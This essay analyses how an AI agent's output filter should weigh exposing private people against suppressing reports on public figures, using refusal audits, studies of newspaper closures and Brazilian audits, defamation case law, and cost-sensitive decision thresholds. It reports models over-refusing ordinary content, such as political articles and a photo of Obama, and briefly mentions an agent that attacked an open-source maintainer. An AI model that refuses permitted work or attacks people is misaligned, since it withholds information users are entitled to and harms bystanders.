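GPT-4.1 refused articles about American political figures more often than articles in any other category, with Biden first, then Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Length may account for some of what looks like protection of the powerful, since GPT-4.1 gave it as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, and articles on presidents are long. But length can't be the full explanation, because the model refused a long article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China and repeated more than 380 articles that were longer.

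The fall from 3.9% to 1.2% is evidence that developers sometimes loosen their filters. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, and the audit supports this. But Dai and colleagues also found newer models replacing open refusals with summaries, redactions or answers that stopped partway. They did not count these in the refusal rate, so the drop may overstate how much more information got through.

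*LLMs can now identify public figures in images* (Woolf, 2025) describes a smaller test that deals with identity more directly. In July 2025, Woolf, a programmer, gave six models a photograph of Barack Obama from his 2008 campaign and asked them to name every notable person in it. Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him. GPT-4.1 replied that it could not help, and Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop. Like a trimmed report, Claude's reply was accurate but left out the main fact, the speaker's identity.

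Woolf then tried a photograph of himself, and none of the six models named him. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the obvious explanation is a rule against identifying anyone from a face. Such a rule prevents every exposure error of this type but makes a suppression error for every public figure. That trade-off may be reasonable for photographs, since a tool that names strangers would help stalkers. But the same rule applied to a text about a president's record would remove the president from it.

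The models that did answer were not always right. In a picture of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, Mistral's model misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. Woolf used only a few pictures, and developers have since replaced these models, so his results show two different policies rather than how current systems behave.

### What public scrutiny is worth

None of these studies puts a value on the missing information. Economists have tried to value scrutiny in other settings by studying places that suddenly lost or gained it.

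In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied what American local governments paid to borrow after a local newspaper closed. They reasoned that officials are more likely to waste money or do worse when nobody is watching, so lenders want a higher interest rate to cover the risk. They compared municipal bonds from 1999 to 2015 in counties where a newspaper had closed with those in similar counties where none had (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2018). Yields, the annual return that investors demand, were about 5 basis points (0.05 percentage points) higher after a closure. The difference was about 10 basis points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project such as a toll road.

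The researchers put the cost at $650,000 for an average bond issue. A 2018 summary by Gao, Lee and Murphy ties that figure to a rise of 10 basis points (0.1%), so a rise of 5 would cost about half as much. A town that borrows $65 million for ten years at an extra 0.1% pays $65,000 more a year, or $650,000 over the life of the loan.

A failing local economy can close a newspaper and also makes borrowing more expensive, so Gao and colleagues tried to rule it out as the cause of the higher borrowing costs. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, a report by a group that campaigns for local journalism, describes two of their checks. First, borrowing costs did not rise in neighbouring counties that had similar economies but kept their news coverage. Second, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising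 away from newspapers and arrived in different places at different times. If the timing had little to do with how well a town managed its money, the closures Craigslist caused should show the effect of losing the paper itself. Closures also coincided with higher government wages and larger deficits, which fits the explanation that officials had become less careful.

The other study, Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, concerns elections in Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities at random, auditing how they had spent federal money, and releasing the findings to the public and the media. The study compared municipalities audited before the 2004 elections with others that had the same level of reported corruption but were audited afterwards, too late for voters to read the findings before voting. The sample was 373 municipalities, according to *Politicians,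 Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised studies.

An earlier version of *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* reports that the audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%. If 40 of every 100 mayors would otherwise have won, about 32 did. The effect was larger in towns with a radio station. An audit report does little in a government archive, and radio apparently brought it to people who would never have looked it up. An agent that summarises public records for a local audience would do similar work.

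### Why these figures don't give the cost of one blocked text

Suppose a closed newspaper would have run 200 articles a year about local government over the ten years of the loan. Dividing $650,000 by those 2,000 articles gives $325 per article, but that probably isn't the cost of a suppression error.

The division fails because the articles do not contribute equally. Most reports on council meetings change nothing, while one report on a rigged contract may save millions. Harm from exposure can be similarly uneven, with a few severe cases accounting for most of it. The prospect of coverage also restrains officials. They would probably behave as before if a filter blocked one article in 2,000, because they would still expect coverage. But if it blocked every article that names an official, they might stop worrying about coverage, and the loss could be close to that of the newspaper closing.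 The harm from blocking one more text therefore depends on how many others the filter blocks.

The studies also measure something other than a filter's mistakes. Bond yields reflect what investors care about, so they don't capture a councillor's harassment of his staff unless it affects the town's ability to repay. In Brazil, government auditors had examined the accounts before publication, whereas an agent's draft may be wrong. Replacing a mayor's name with "the mayor" also would not have hidden him from voters in his own town. A filter does more damage to reports about a deputy or a contractor, whom readers can't identify from a job title.

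So neither study can tell us how much harm one suppression error does, but both give reason to doubt that the harm is zero. A developer may hear no complaints about withheld reports even if withholding them does harm, just as people in a county without a newspaper paid more and probably never connected the higher cost to the missing coverage.

### Can a human publish it instead?

A sceptic may answer that an agent's silence does little harm, because the person who runs the agent, or any reporter, can still publish. If the roads official's contracts are on a public website, somebody else can find them. Nobody can similarly undo the exposure of a private person, so the sceptic concludes that the filter should withhold in doubtful cases.

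The argument is strong for famous people. Thousands of journalists write about a head of government, so a filter that blocks one agent's post about him removes almost nothing from public knowledge. It is weaker for the people whom a filter is more likely to misclassify. Gao and colleagues found that newspaper closures raised local government borrowing costs most in counties with few newspapers. Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* adds that online media did not make up for the lost papers. The records were often still public, so anyone could have written about them, but apparently too few people did. A residents' group in such a county might use an agent because no reporter attends the meetings.

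Human writers also increasingly rely on language models for information. Peters and colleagues cite a survey in which weekly use of generative AI to find information had doubled in a year to 24%, and an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election. A reporter who asks an agent to search a council's records and gets a summary that omits the roads official may never learn that there was a story to publish.

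Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, has entries on serving members of the US Congress and the British Parliament. *What did Elon change?* (2025) finds that these entries tend to rely on weaker sources than Wikipedia's. In the two entries it examines closely, on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, Grokipedia gives more prominence to alleged controversies than Wikipedia does. So a system that writes freely about politicians does not necessarily scrutinize them better. A filter that blocked a badly sourced accusation might improve such a site.

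### Delay

Even if a human eventually publishes the report, it may come too late. In Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom (1991), the European Court of Human Rights called news "a perishable commodity" and warned that even a short delay could take away all its value and interest. The case was about court orders that stopped two newspapers from reporting on the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer.

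The Brazilian audits show how much timing can matter. Towns in both groups eventually got their reports, but the mayors' results differed because only one group's voters had them before the election. If a filter blocks a draft about a mayor on the Thursday before a vote and a human releases it the following Tuesday, a record of the filter's errors may list the case as corrected, even though the release came too late for voters to use the information in that election.

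Much of what an agent might find is less urgent. A report on the roads official's wasteful contracts can still lead to an investigation if it comes out next month. A delay of a few days does the most harm when it runs past a vote, a court deadline or the signing of a contract. The agent may have information that such a date is near, but a filter that reads only the draft usually won't.

### The same error in every copy

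The objection that somebody else can publish also depends on others judging the case independently. Newspaper editors disagree, so a story that one turns down may appear elsewhere. If many agents use the same filter, they may all turn down a story for the same reason.

Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms choose job applicants using either their own judgement or a shared ranking algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single firm's judgement, the firms as a group can end up with worse hires, because no other firm independently assesses an applicant the algorithm wrongly ranks low.

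Suppose ten agents independently draft a report on the roads official, and each agent's filter has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking its draft. In both of the following cases, the filters block one draft in ten on average.

| | Ten filters with independent errors | Ten copies of one filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten drafts about a public figure stay out | 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion | 10% |
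| Chance that at least one draft exposing a private person gets out, if each filter wrongly passes it 10% of the time | 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% | 10% |

When agents use different filters, information that one filter blocks may get past another. This helps the public learn about a powerful person, since one published report is usually enough to inform people. It also puts private people at greater risk, because publishing someone's address even once can do harm. If the agents all use copies of the same filter, complete suppression becomes more likely and exposure less likely, even if each copy's error rates stay the same.

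Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. Dai and colleagues found little overlap between the subjects that different models refused most, which suggests that a report blocked by one company's system might pass through another's. They also found that a single model could be inconsistent. GPT-4.1 refused the article "Anti-abortion movements" 75 of the 100 times they submitted it. More recent models may overlap more on some topics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna all refused abortion more than any other political topic, while the Llama models' refusals were concentrated on other subjects too, including Gaza and Ukraine.

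A small filter that anyone can download is closer to the column of identical copies. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, gives the same probabilities for the same text wherever it runs. Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, carries over to every copy and to versions that others build from it. If such a filter classifies the roads official as private, every agent that uses it is likely to treat her that way, and the company that released the filter may have no way to correct the copies.

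## How have courts weighed the two errors?

Judges in defamation cases face a similar choice between two errors. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and a court often can't be certain that the statement was false or that the publisher was careless. If the rules favour plaintiffs, publishers will sometimes pay damages over accurate reports, and others will drop accurate reports to avoid the risk. If the rules favour publishers, some people will get nothing after a falsehood ruins their reputation. American courts mostly set different rules for public and private plaintiffs, whereas European courts weigh the interests in each case.

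### Criticism of officials

In 1960 the New York Times printed an advertisement that supported civil rights demonstrations by Black students in Alabama and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. A jury awarded him $500,000. Under Alabama law, the newspaper's only defence was to prove that its statements were true.

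The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It ruled that a public official can't recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to ill will. Carelessness is not enough, so the Times won even though it had failed to check the advertisement against reports in its own files.

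The Court tolerated some false statements to protect true ones. In the central passage, quoted in Penney (2022), Justice William Brennan wrote that critics may keep quiet about things they rightly believe to be true because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense. Through this chilling effect, a law aimed only at falsehoods can also suppress accurate criticism. The Court reduced this effect, but in doing so left some officials without compensation for real harm.

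In Rosenblatt v. Baer (1966), the Court applied the rule at least to government employees who have, or appear to the public to have, substantial responsibility for government affairs. A town's head of roads would probably qualify even if she were little known elsewhere, because the rule doesn't depend on fame. A filter that judged her status by how often her name appears in text would be using the wrong test.

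### Why private people get more protection

The Court soon extended the Sullivan rule to public figures outside government, including a university football coach. In 1971 some justices proposed applying it to any report on a matter of public interest, even if the plaintiff was a private person. The Court rejected that proposal in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974).

Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called Gertz a communist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court gave two reasons for protecting private people like him more than officials and public figures. Officials and public figures usually have better access to the media, and so a more realistic chance of answering a false statement. Most have also chosen a role that invites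 scrutiny. The Court considered this choice more important than the chance to reply, and it acknowledged in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the harm. The point about replying applies only to false statements, since a reply can't correct the publication of a true fact such as a home address.

States may therefore let a private plaintiff win by proving a lesser fault, such as negligence, but they may not hold a blameless publisher liable. The Court also ruled that a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual harm, including humiliation and distress, but can't collect damages meant to punish the publisher.

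The *Gertz* opinion treats a few very famous or powerful people as public for all purposes. More commonly, someone joins a particular controversy, or "is drawn into" it, and becomes a limited-purpose public figure. A court decides whether this has happened by looking at what the person did in the controversy that gave rise to the statement.

The Court classified Gertz as a private person because none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, he had played a minimal part in the inquest into the young man's death, and he had not discussed the case with the press. A program that counted mentions of his name might well have classified him as public, since he had published several books and articles and served in civic groups.

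Under this test, a court could reasonably treat Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked, as either a public or a private figure. He closed the agent's request in a public thread, but he was doing routine project work, not trying to influence a public debate. The court would probably ignore the fame that the attack brought him, because the Supreme Court ruled in Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979) that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making the victim a public figure. A filter needs a similar restriction, because otherwise a burst of posts about a private person could make that person look public and let more posts through.

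In *Gertz*, the justices considered weighing each case separately but decided against it, because the results would be unpredictable and higher courts would struggle to supervise lower ones. They preferred broad rules, though they conceded that the reasons for a rule won't hold in every case it covers. They were also reluctant to let judges decide which subjects are of public interest, since this would mean deciding what information citizens need to govern themselves.

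### When nobody can establish the truth

The rules in *Sullivan* and *Gertz* concern the publisher's fault. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court decided who should lose when the evidence doesn't show whether a statement is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published articles linking Maurice Hepps, the main shareholder of a company that franchised a chain of shops, to organised crime. The common law presumed a defamatory statement was false, so the publisher had to prove it was true.

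The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this burden by five votes to four for newspaper reports on matters of public concern. It held that even a private plaintiff must show that the statement is false, so the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose 100 such disputes remain unresolved and 70 of the statements are true. If publishers bear the burden of proof, they lose all 100 cases, 70 of them wrongly. If plaintiffs bear it, 30 people go without compensation for a falsehood. But if only 20 of the statements are true, putting the burden on plaintiffs leads to 80 wrong results instead of 20. The Court did not know the real proportions, but it put the burden on plaintiffs to avoid deterring true speech on public matters, even if that meant more errors in total.

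In *Hepps*, the subject of the articles was already a matter of public concern, and only their truth was in doubt. When a filter checks a person's name, it may be unclear whether the public has any legitimate interest in that person at all, so the case doesn't mean that a filter should publish whenever someone's public status is uncertain.

American law can also protect the publication of true facts that put a private person in danger. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), a newspaper had printed the full name of a rape victim, copied from a report that the sheriff's department had left in its press room. Florida law prohibited printing such names. The victim testified that a man had telephoned her mother and threatened to rape her again, and that she had moved and changed her phone number. The Supreme Court nevertheless overturned the damages she had won, largely because the newspaper had obtained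 her name lawfully from the government. A filter based on this ruling would let through some of the most harmful exposures. The ruling limits what a state may punish, but a developer is still free to withhold more.

### Schauer's argument about error

In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) gave a more general justification for rules like these, which may look like a simple preference for newspapers.

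Schauer's argument starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Witnesses misremember, juries misjudge, and lawyers can't fully predict how a judge will apply a rule. Speakers know this, so some stay silent even when their speech would be lawful. Lawmakers can make one kind of mistake rarer, but usually only by making the opposite mistake more common. Criminal courts face the same tradeoff, and they require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Schauer similarly argued that wrongly punishing lawful speech is generally worse than wrongly excusing unlawful speech, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution gives speech special value. The rules should therefore make wrongful punishment the rarer error.

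Much of this applies to an output filter, which will misjudge some people whatever its settings. Its developer can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. But the claim that suppression is worse comes from the First Amendment. Someone who cared more about privacy could accept everything Schauer wrote about unavoidable error and still conclude that the filter should lean towards withholding.

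### Objections to the chilling effect

Schauer's argument would be stronger with evidence of how many people stay silent and how much a different rule would help. He acknowledged that his assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*.

Kendrick bases her criticism on this difficulty in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*. She accepts that legal risk silences some people. But she objects that a court choosing between a negligence rule and an actual-malice rule, for example, would need to know how much speech each one deters, and would therefore have to predict how people would behave under a rule that isn't in force. The evidence is too crude for such a fine comparison. On her account, fear of chilling speech can give courts a reason to protect speakers, but courts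 can't determine from that fear alone how much protection to give.

Researchers have since measured some chilling effects. The Cato Institute cites Penney's 2016 finding that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. This is good evidence that fear can change what people do, but it concerns readers who feared surveillance, not writers who feared a libel suit, so it doesn't answer Kendrick. In his 2022 article, Penney argues that the usual explanation of fear of legal punishment is too narrow, and that people also fall silent to conform to social norms. He expects the effect to be greatest when a threat is aimed at someone personally.

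Kendrick's problem is smaller for a filter's developer than for a court. The developer can run the same thousand drafts through two versions of the filter and count what each withholds, while a court can't rerun a year of journalism under a different libel law. The developer still couldn't count the drafts that people never write.

Another objection is that exposure also silences people. The Supreme Court ruled in Counterman v. Colorado (2023) that prosecutors in threat cases must prove at least recklessness, partly so that speakers need not fear punishment for lawful words. Norton (2025) replies in *Fear and Free Speech* that threats and stalking can silence their targets at least as directly as fear of punishment silences speakers, because many targets stop going out, using the phone or posting online. *The First Amendment of Fear* (2025) also finds speech interests on both sides of such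 cases.

This weakens Schauer's reason for preferring one error, because a private person who withdraws from public life after an agent publishes her address has also lost some of her freedom to speak. The same point does less to justify withholding a report on a minister's expenses, since such a report is unlikely to drive the minister out of public debate. The facts can't settle everything here either. Schauer's later essay *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry* points out that the main question in many defamation and privacy cases is which harms the law may punish, rather than whether any harm occurred.

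The Supreme Court has not applied the idea of a chilling effect consistently either. *Chill*, an article in the Texas Law Review, compares two of its decisions. In one, the Court dismissed a challenge from lawyers and journalists who had avoided sensitive conversations because the government might be listening. In the other, it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their donors to the state, and the dissenting justices complained that the majority had not required proof of an actual burden. *Chill* still favours stronger protection, because the public loses information whenever a speaker stays silent. A developer who borrows the idea from American law should therefore treat it as a reason to worry about suppression, but not as a measure of how much harm suppression does.

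### Balancing in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10. The European Court of Human Rights holds that in principle the two rights deserve equal respect, so unlike Schauer, it can't start from a general preference for speech and must ask how much each right matters in the particular case. It also reviews decisions from dozens of countries with different traditions. If a national court has applied the right criteria, the European Court needs strong reasons to replace that court's conclusion with its own.

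It set out those criteria in two judgments on 7 February 2012. Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2) concerned magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco, including one taken on a skiing holiday while her father, Prince Rainier, was ill. Axel Springer v. Germany concerned reports in the newspaper Bild about a television actor's arrest for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival. In both, the court considered:

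- whether the report contributed to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person was, and what the report was about
- how the person had behaved before the report, including towards the media
- the content, form and consequences of the publication

For the photographs, the court also considered the circumstances in which the photographer had taken them. For the newspaper reports, it also considered how Bild had obtained the information, whether the information was true, and how severe the penalty was.

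Caroline lost her case. The German courts had allowed the holiday picture because it accompanied an article on how the family was dealing with the prince's illness, and the European Court accepted their reasoning. The German courts had also banned Bild's reports about the actor, but the European Court ruled by twelve votes to five that this ban violated the newspaper's freedom of expression. The actor was well known for playing a police superintendent and had given interviews about his private life. Police had arrested him in a public place, and prosecutors had confirmed the facts.

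Fame is only one of these criteria. A princess is public by almost any definition, but that alone would not justify publishing every photograph of her. A filter that classified her as "public" and then let everything through would leave out most of the court's analysis. But the outcome of balancing is hard to predict. Two German courts had disagreed about how prominent the actor was, even with evidence and lawyers on both sides. The American justices had rejected case-by-case balancing in *Gertz* partly to avoid such uncertainty.

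The Court of Justice of the European Union gave privacy more weight in Google Spain (2014). Mario Costeja González had complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. The court ruled that a person can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that name. The exception is when the public has a stronger interest for particular reasons, such as "the role played by the data subject in public life".

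This reverses the preference in *Sullivan*, since the public needs a special reason to see the result. But removing a link does less damage than blocking a text, because the newspaper's page can stay online and people can still find it by searching for something other than the name. An output filter that redacts a name has a roughly similar effect, while one that blocks the whole draft withholds far more than the court required of Google.

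### Walters v. OpenAI

American courts have begun to apply their public-figure rules to text from language models. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

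A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a full trial. It found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what he already knew, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor any recoverable damages. The court also treated Walters as a public figure, or at least as a limited-purpose one in this dispute, because he had a syndicated programme with a large audience and was a prominent speaker on gun rights. In line with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Gertz*, it noted that his audience gave him a better chance than most people to answer false statements. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and the court found that he could not.

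Actual malice is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what the publisher knew or suspected, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the sentence on Walters before Riehl read it. A public figure may therefore find it almost impossible to win such a case, however damaging the false statement. A private person would not have to prove actual malice but would still have to prove fault, which Walters had also failed to do.

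The status ruling is a weak precedent because the court had other grounds for its decision and other courts don't have to follow a trial court. An agent that publishes on the open web may also leave its developer with fewer defences than OpenAI had. Readers may see no warning about errors, and some, unlike Riehl, may believe the agent's post and pass it on.

### Decisions before publication

All these courts judged statements after people had made them. They had evidence, arguments from both parties and months to think, and the loser could usually appeal. A filter may have only the draft and a few milliseconds. It gets no input from the person named or from readers who would want the information. A burden of proof like the one in *Hepps* also helps little when nobody can offer proof.

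A closer comparison is prior restraint, in which a government stops a publication in advance, for example by court order or licensing. American courts are more suspicious of this than of punishment afterwards. FIRE, a free-speech group, quotes the legal scholar Alexander Bickel's remark that a criminal statute "chills" while a prior restraint "freezes". A writer who faces a possible penalty can still publish and defend the text in court. If the government stops the text first, a judge has to guess at harm that hasn't happened, and the public can't read the text to check the guess. The European Court of Human Rights also warned in Observer and Guardian that delay can make news worthless.

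A censor's job also gives him more reason to prohibit than to permit. To address this, the Supreme Court in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film licensing case, required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the law did not protect the film. It allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime. A developer could similarly set a short time limit for human review and make the reviewer justify a refusal.

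The argument against prior restraint is weakest for private contact details. It depends on punishment or compensation afterwards being an adequate substitute for stopping the text, but damages can't make an address secret again, and a victim may not be able to identify an agent's anonymous operator. European law leaves more room for an exception for contact details, because the European Court of Human Rights doesn't prohibit prior restraints as such, though it examines them with particular care.

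A private company's filter is not legally a prior restraint in the United States, because the First Amendment limits only the government. The amendment applied to Sullivan's lawsuit for damages against a newspaper because an Alabama court had used the state's power to enforce the award. A developer that stops its own agent from publishing a draft uses no state power, and neither does an editor who turns down an article. Social media companies claim similar editorial freedom. *Chill* describes how Florida and Texas passed laws to restrict these companies' moderation of posts, and how the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) without a final answer.

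The First Amendment would apply if a government forced the company to block certain names, or prohibited the publication itself, as with the New Jersey address law at issue in Kratovil v. New Brunswick. Without government involvement, a residents' group whose agent can't name the roads official has no First Amendment claim against the filter's developer, even if the filter blocked the name by mistake.

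## How does a threshold follow from the costs of the two errors?

Suppose a filter estimates a 15% chance that a named person is private. It then has to publish the passage, withhold it or ask a human. The court decisions show which error a legal system treats as worse, but they don't give a developer a threshold to compare with the 15%. A developer can calculate one with decision theory, but only after somebody states how bad each error is relative to the other.

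### The rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. The program should take the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. In the paper's example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Let p be the probability that the person is private, E the cost of an exposure error and S the cost of a suppression error. Correct decisions have zero cost. E and S will differ between a home address and a remark about official conduct, but one pair is enough to show how the rule works.

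- Publishing is a mistake only if the person is private, so its expected cost is p × E.
- Withholding is a mistake only if the person is public, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × S.

The filter should withhold when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × S. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (E + S) > S, and so:

withhold when p > S ÷ (E + S)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If exposure is nine times as bad as suppression, then E = 9, S = 1 and the threshold is 0.1. The person with a 15% chance of being private is probably public, but the filter should still withhold the passage, because publishing has an expected cost of 1.35 and withholding has an expected cost of 0.85. If suppression is four times as bad as exposure, then E = 1, S = 4 and the threshold is 0.8. The filter then publishes even when the person is probably private, unless that probability is above 80%.

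The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, E ÷ S. Costs of 900 and 100 give the same threshold as 9 and 1, so a developer doesn't need to put either harm in dollars. Many programs don't take the ratio as an input. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* says is most likely not the best choice for a given task. A developer who keeps the default in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. A developer who hears only from exposed people, and so sets S at zero, gets a threshold of zero, and the filter then withholds every name that has any chance of belonging to a private person.

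Elkan also warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A developer who counts a lost report about an official as a cost of withholding, and the published report as a benefit of publishing, counts the same report twice. At 9:1, this raises the threshold from 0.1 to 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18, so the filter now publishes the passage about the person with a 15% chance of being private. Elkan found a similar inconsistency in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table gave refusing a loan a different cost depending on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same either way.

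### Calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if p is calibrated. For example, about 30% of the people with an estimate of 30% should be private. Suppose instead that a filter gives 100 people an estimate of 5%, but 20 of them are private. At a threshold of 0.1, it publishes all 100 passages, which costs 20 × 9 = 180. Withholding them all would have cost 80 × 1 = 80.

Language models often make this kind of mistake. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models judge about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and compared the probability each model gave its answer with how often it was right. All six were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides it by a single number (the temperature) and converts the result back. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the scaling reduced the models' calibration error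 by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling did not change any of the models' decisions in this test, because the threshold was 50% and scaling never moves an estimate across 50%. At other thresholds, it can change many decisions. With a temperature of 2.7, an estimate of 1% becomes about 15%, and with 9.0 it becomes about 38%. A filter with a threshold of 10% would publish a passage with that 1% estimate before either correction and withhold it afterwards. So calibration matters more when one error is much worse than the other, since the threshold is then far from 50%.

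Hu's texts were about harmful content, and the six models were fairly small, so a name filter could be better or worse calibrated than those models. The developer would have to check its calibration on the agent's drafts. For a program that ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan suggests the simpler remedy of trying several cut-offs on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This avoids relying on the probabilities, but somebody still has to decide who in the examples is private.

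### Two filters and 10,000 names

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent's drafts name 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are private and 9,000 are public. The developer can choose between two filters, which might be the same model with different thresholds.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of private people it withholds | 95% | 99% |
| Share of public people it withholds | 5% | 20% |
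| Exposure errors | 50 | 10 |
| Suppression errors | 450 | 1,800 |
| Cost at 9:1 | 50 × 9 + 450 = 900 | 10 × 9 + 1,800 = 1,890 |

B misses far fewer private people, but at this cost ratio it does about twice as much harm as A. Both do much less harm than having no filter, which would cause 1,000 exposures with a total cost of 9,000. Withholding everybody would have the same total cost.

The developer may be unsure about the ratio of 9, but can calculate how high it would have to be for B to be the better choice. B prevents 40 more exposures than A and causes 1,350 more suppressions, so it is better only if one exposure is worse than 1,350 ÷ 40 = 33.75 suppressions. A developer who thinks the right ratio is between 5 and 20 can choose A without settling on a number.

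### The share of private people

The break-even ratio of 33.75 holds only when 10% of the people named are private. That share will be higher for an agent that writes about disputes between neighbours than for one that summarises parliamentary debates. The next table varies only this share, the base rate, for the same two filters.

| Private people among 10,000 | Cost of A at 9:1 | Cost of B at 9:1 | B is better above a cost ratio of |
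|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 540 | 1,989 | 371.25 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 1,890 | 33.75 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 | 1,450 | 3.75 |

B is the better filter even at 9:1 when half the people are private. When only 1% are private, nearly everyone whose information B withholds is public, so B is justified only if exposing a private person is considered vastly worse than withholding information about a public one. A developer who tests filters on equal numbers of private and public people could therefore choose B and then use it where A would do less harm.

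Hu found the same effect with real moderation models. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful texts but wrongly flagged only about 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. When at most 5% of texts are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo makes the fewest errors of the six models, despite its many misses. With 5% harmful texts, Qwen2.5-32B does better than OLMo once a miss counts for more than about 3.7 false alarms.

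The base rate also affects the probabilities. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a developer calibrated a filter on text in which 10% of the people were private (odds of 1 to 9) and then uses it on text in which 50% are (odds of 1 to 1). The correction multiplies each person's odds of being private by nine, so an estimate of 5% (1 to 19) becomes about 32% (9 to 19). The threshold stays at 0.1, so the filter should now withhold a passage that it would previously have published.

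The correction assumes that the filter scores private people the same way in both kinds of text. This may be wrong for an agent that moves from parliamentary debates to neighbours' disputes, because the drafts will also describe people differently. In that case the developer needs new labelled examples.

### Referring doubtful cases to a human

A filter can also refer a case to a human reviewer. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should do this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the simplest form of Chow's rule. If each error costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, the filter refers a case when its estimated probability that the person is public is between 20% and 80%, and decides all other cases.

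Unequal costs shift this review band. Let a review cost 0.2, with E = 9 and S = 1, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Publishing has a lower expected cost than a review when 9p < 0.2, or p is below about 0.022. Withholding has a lower expected cost than a review when 1 − p < 0.2, or p is above 0.8. The filter sends cases between these thresholds to a reviewer. It therefore publishes without a review only when the probability that someone is public is above about 98%, but withholds without one when the probability that someone is private is above 80%.

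Another invented filter, C, shows how much this could save. It is calibrated and sorts 10,000 people, 1,000 of them private, into four groups. The table gives each group's total cost if the filter publishes, withholds or refers every passage in that group.

| Probability of being private | People | Publish | Withhold | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | **720** | 7,920 | 1,600 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 1,080 | 880 | **200** |
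| 50% | 200 | 900 | 100 | **40** |
| 87.5% | 800 | 6,300 | **100** | 160 |

Without reviewers, C's lowest possible cost is 1,800, from publishing the first group and withholding the rest. If reviewers check the two middle groups, which hold only 12% of the people, the cost falls to 1,060. Most of the saving comes from the group in which 12% are private people, where the filter would otherwise withhold 880 passages about public figures to protect 120 private people.

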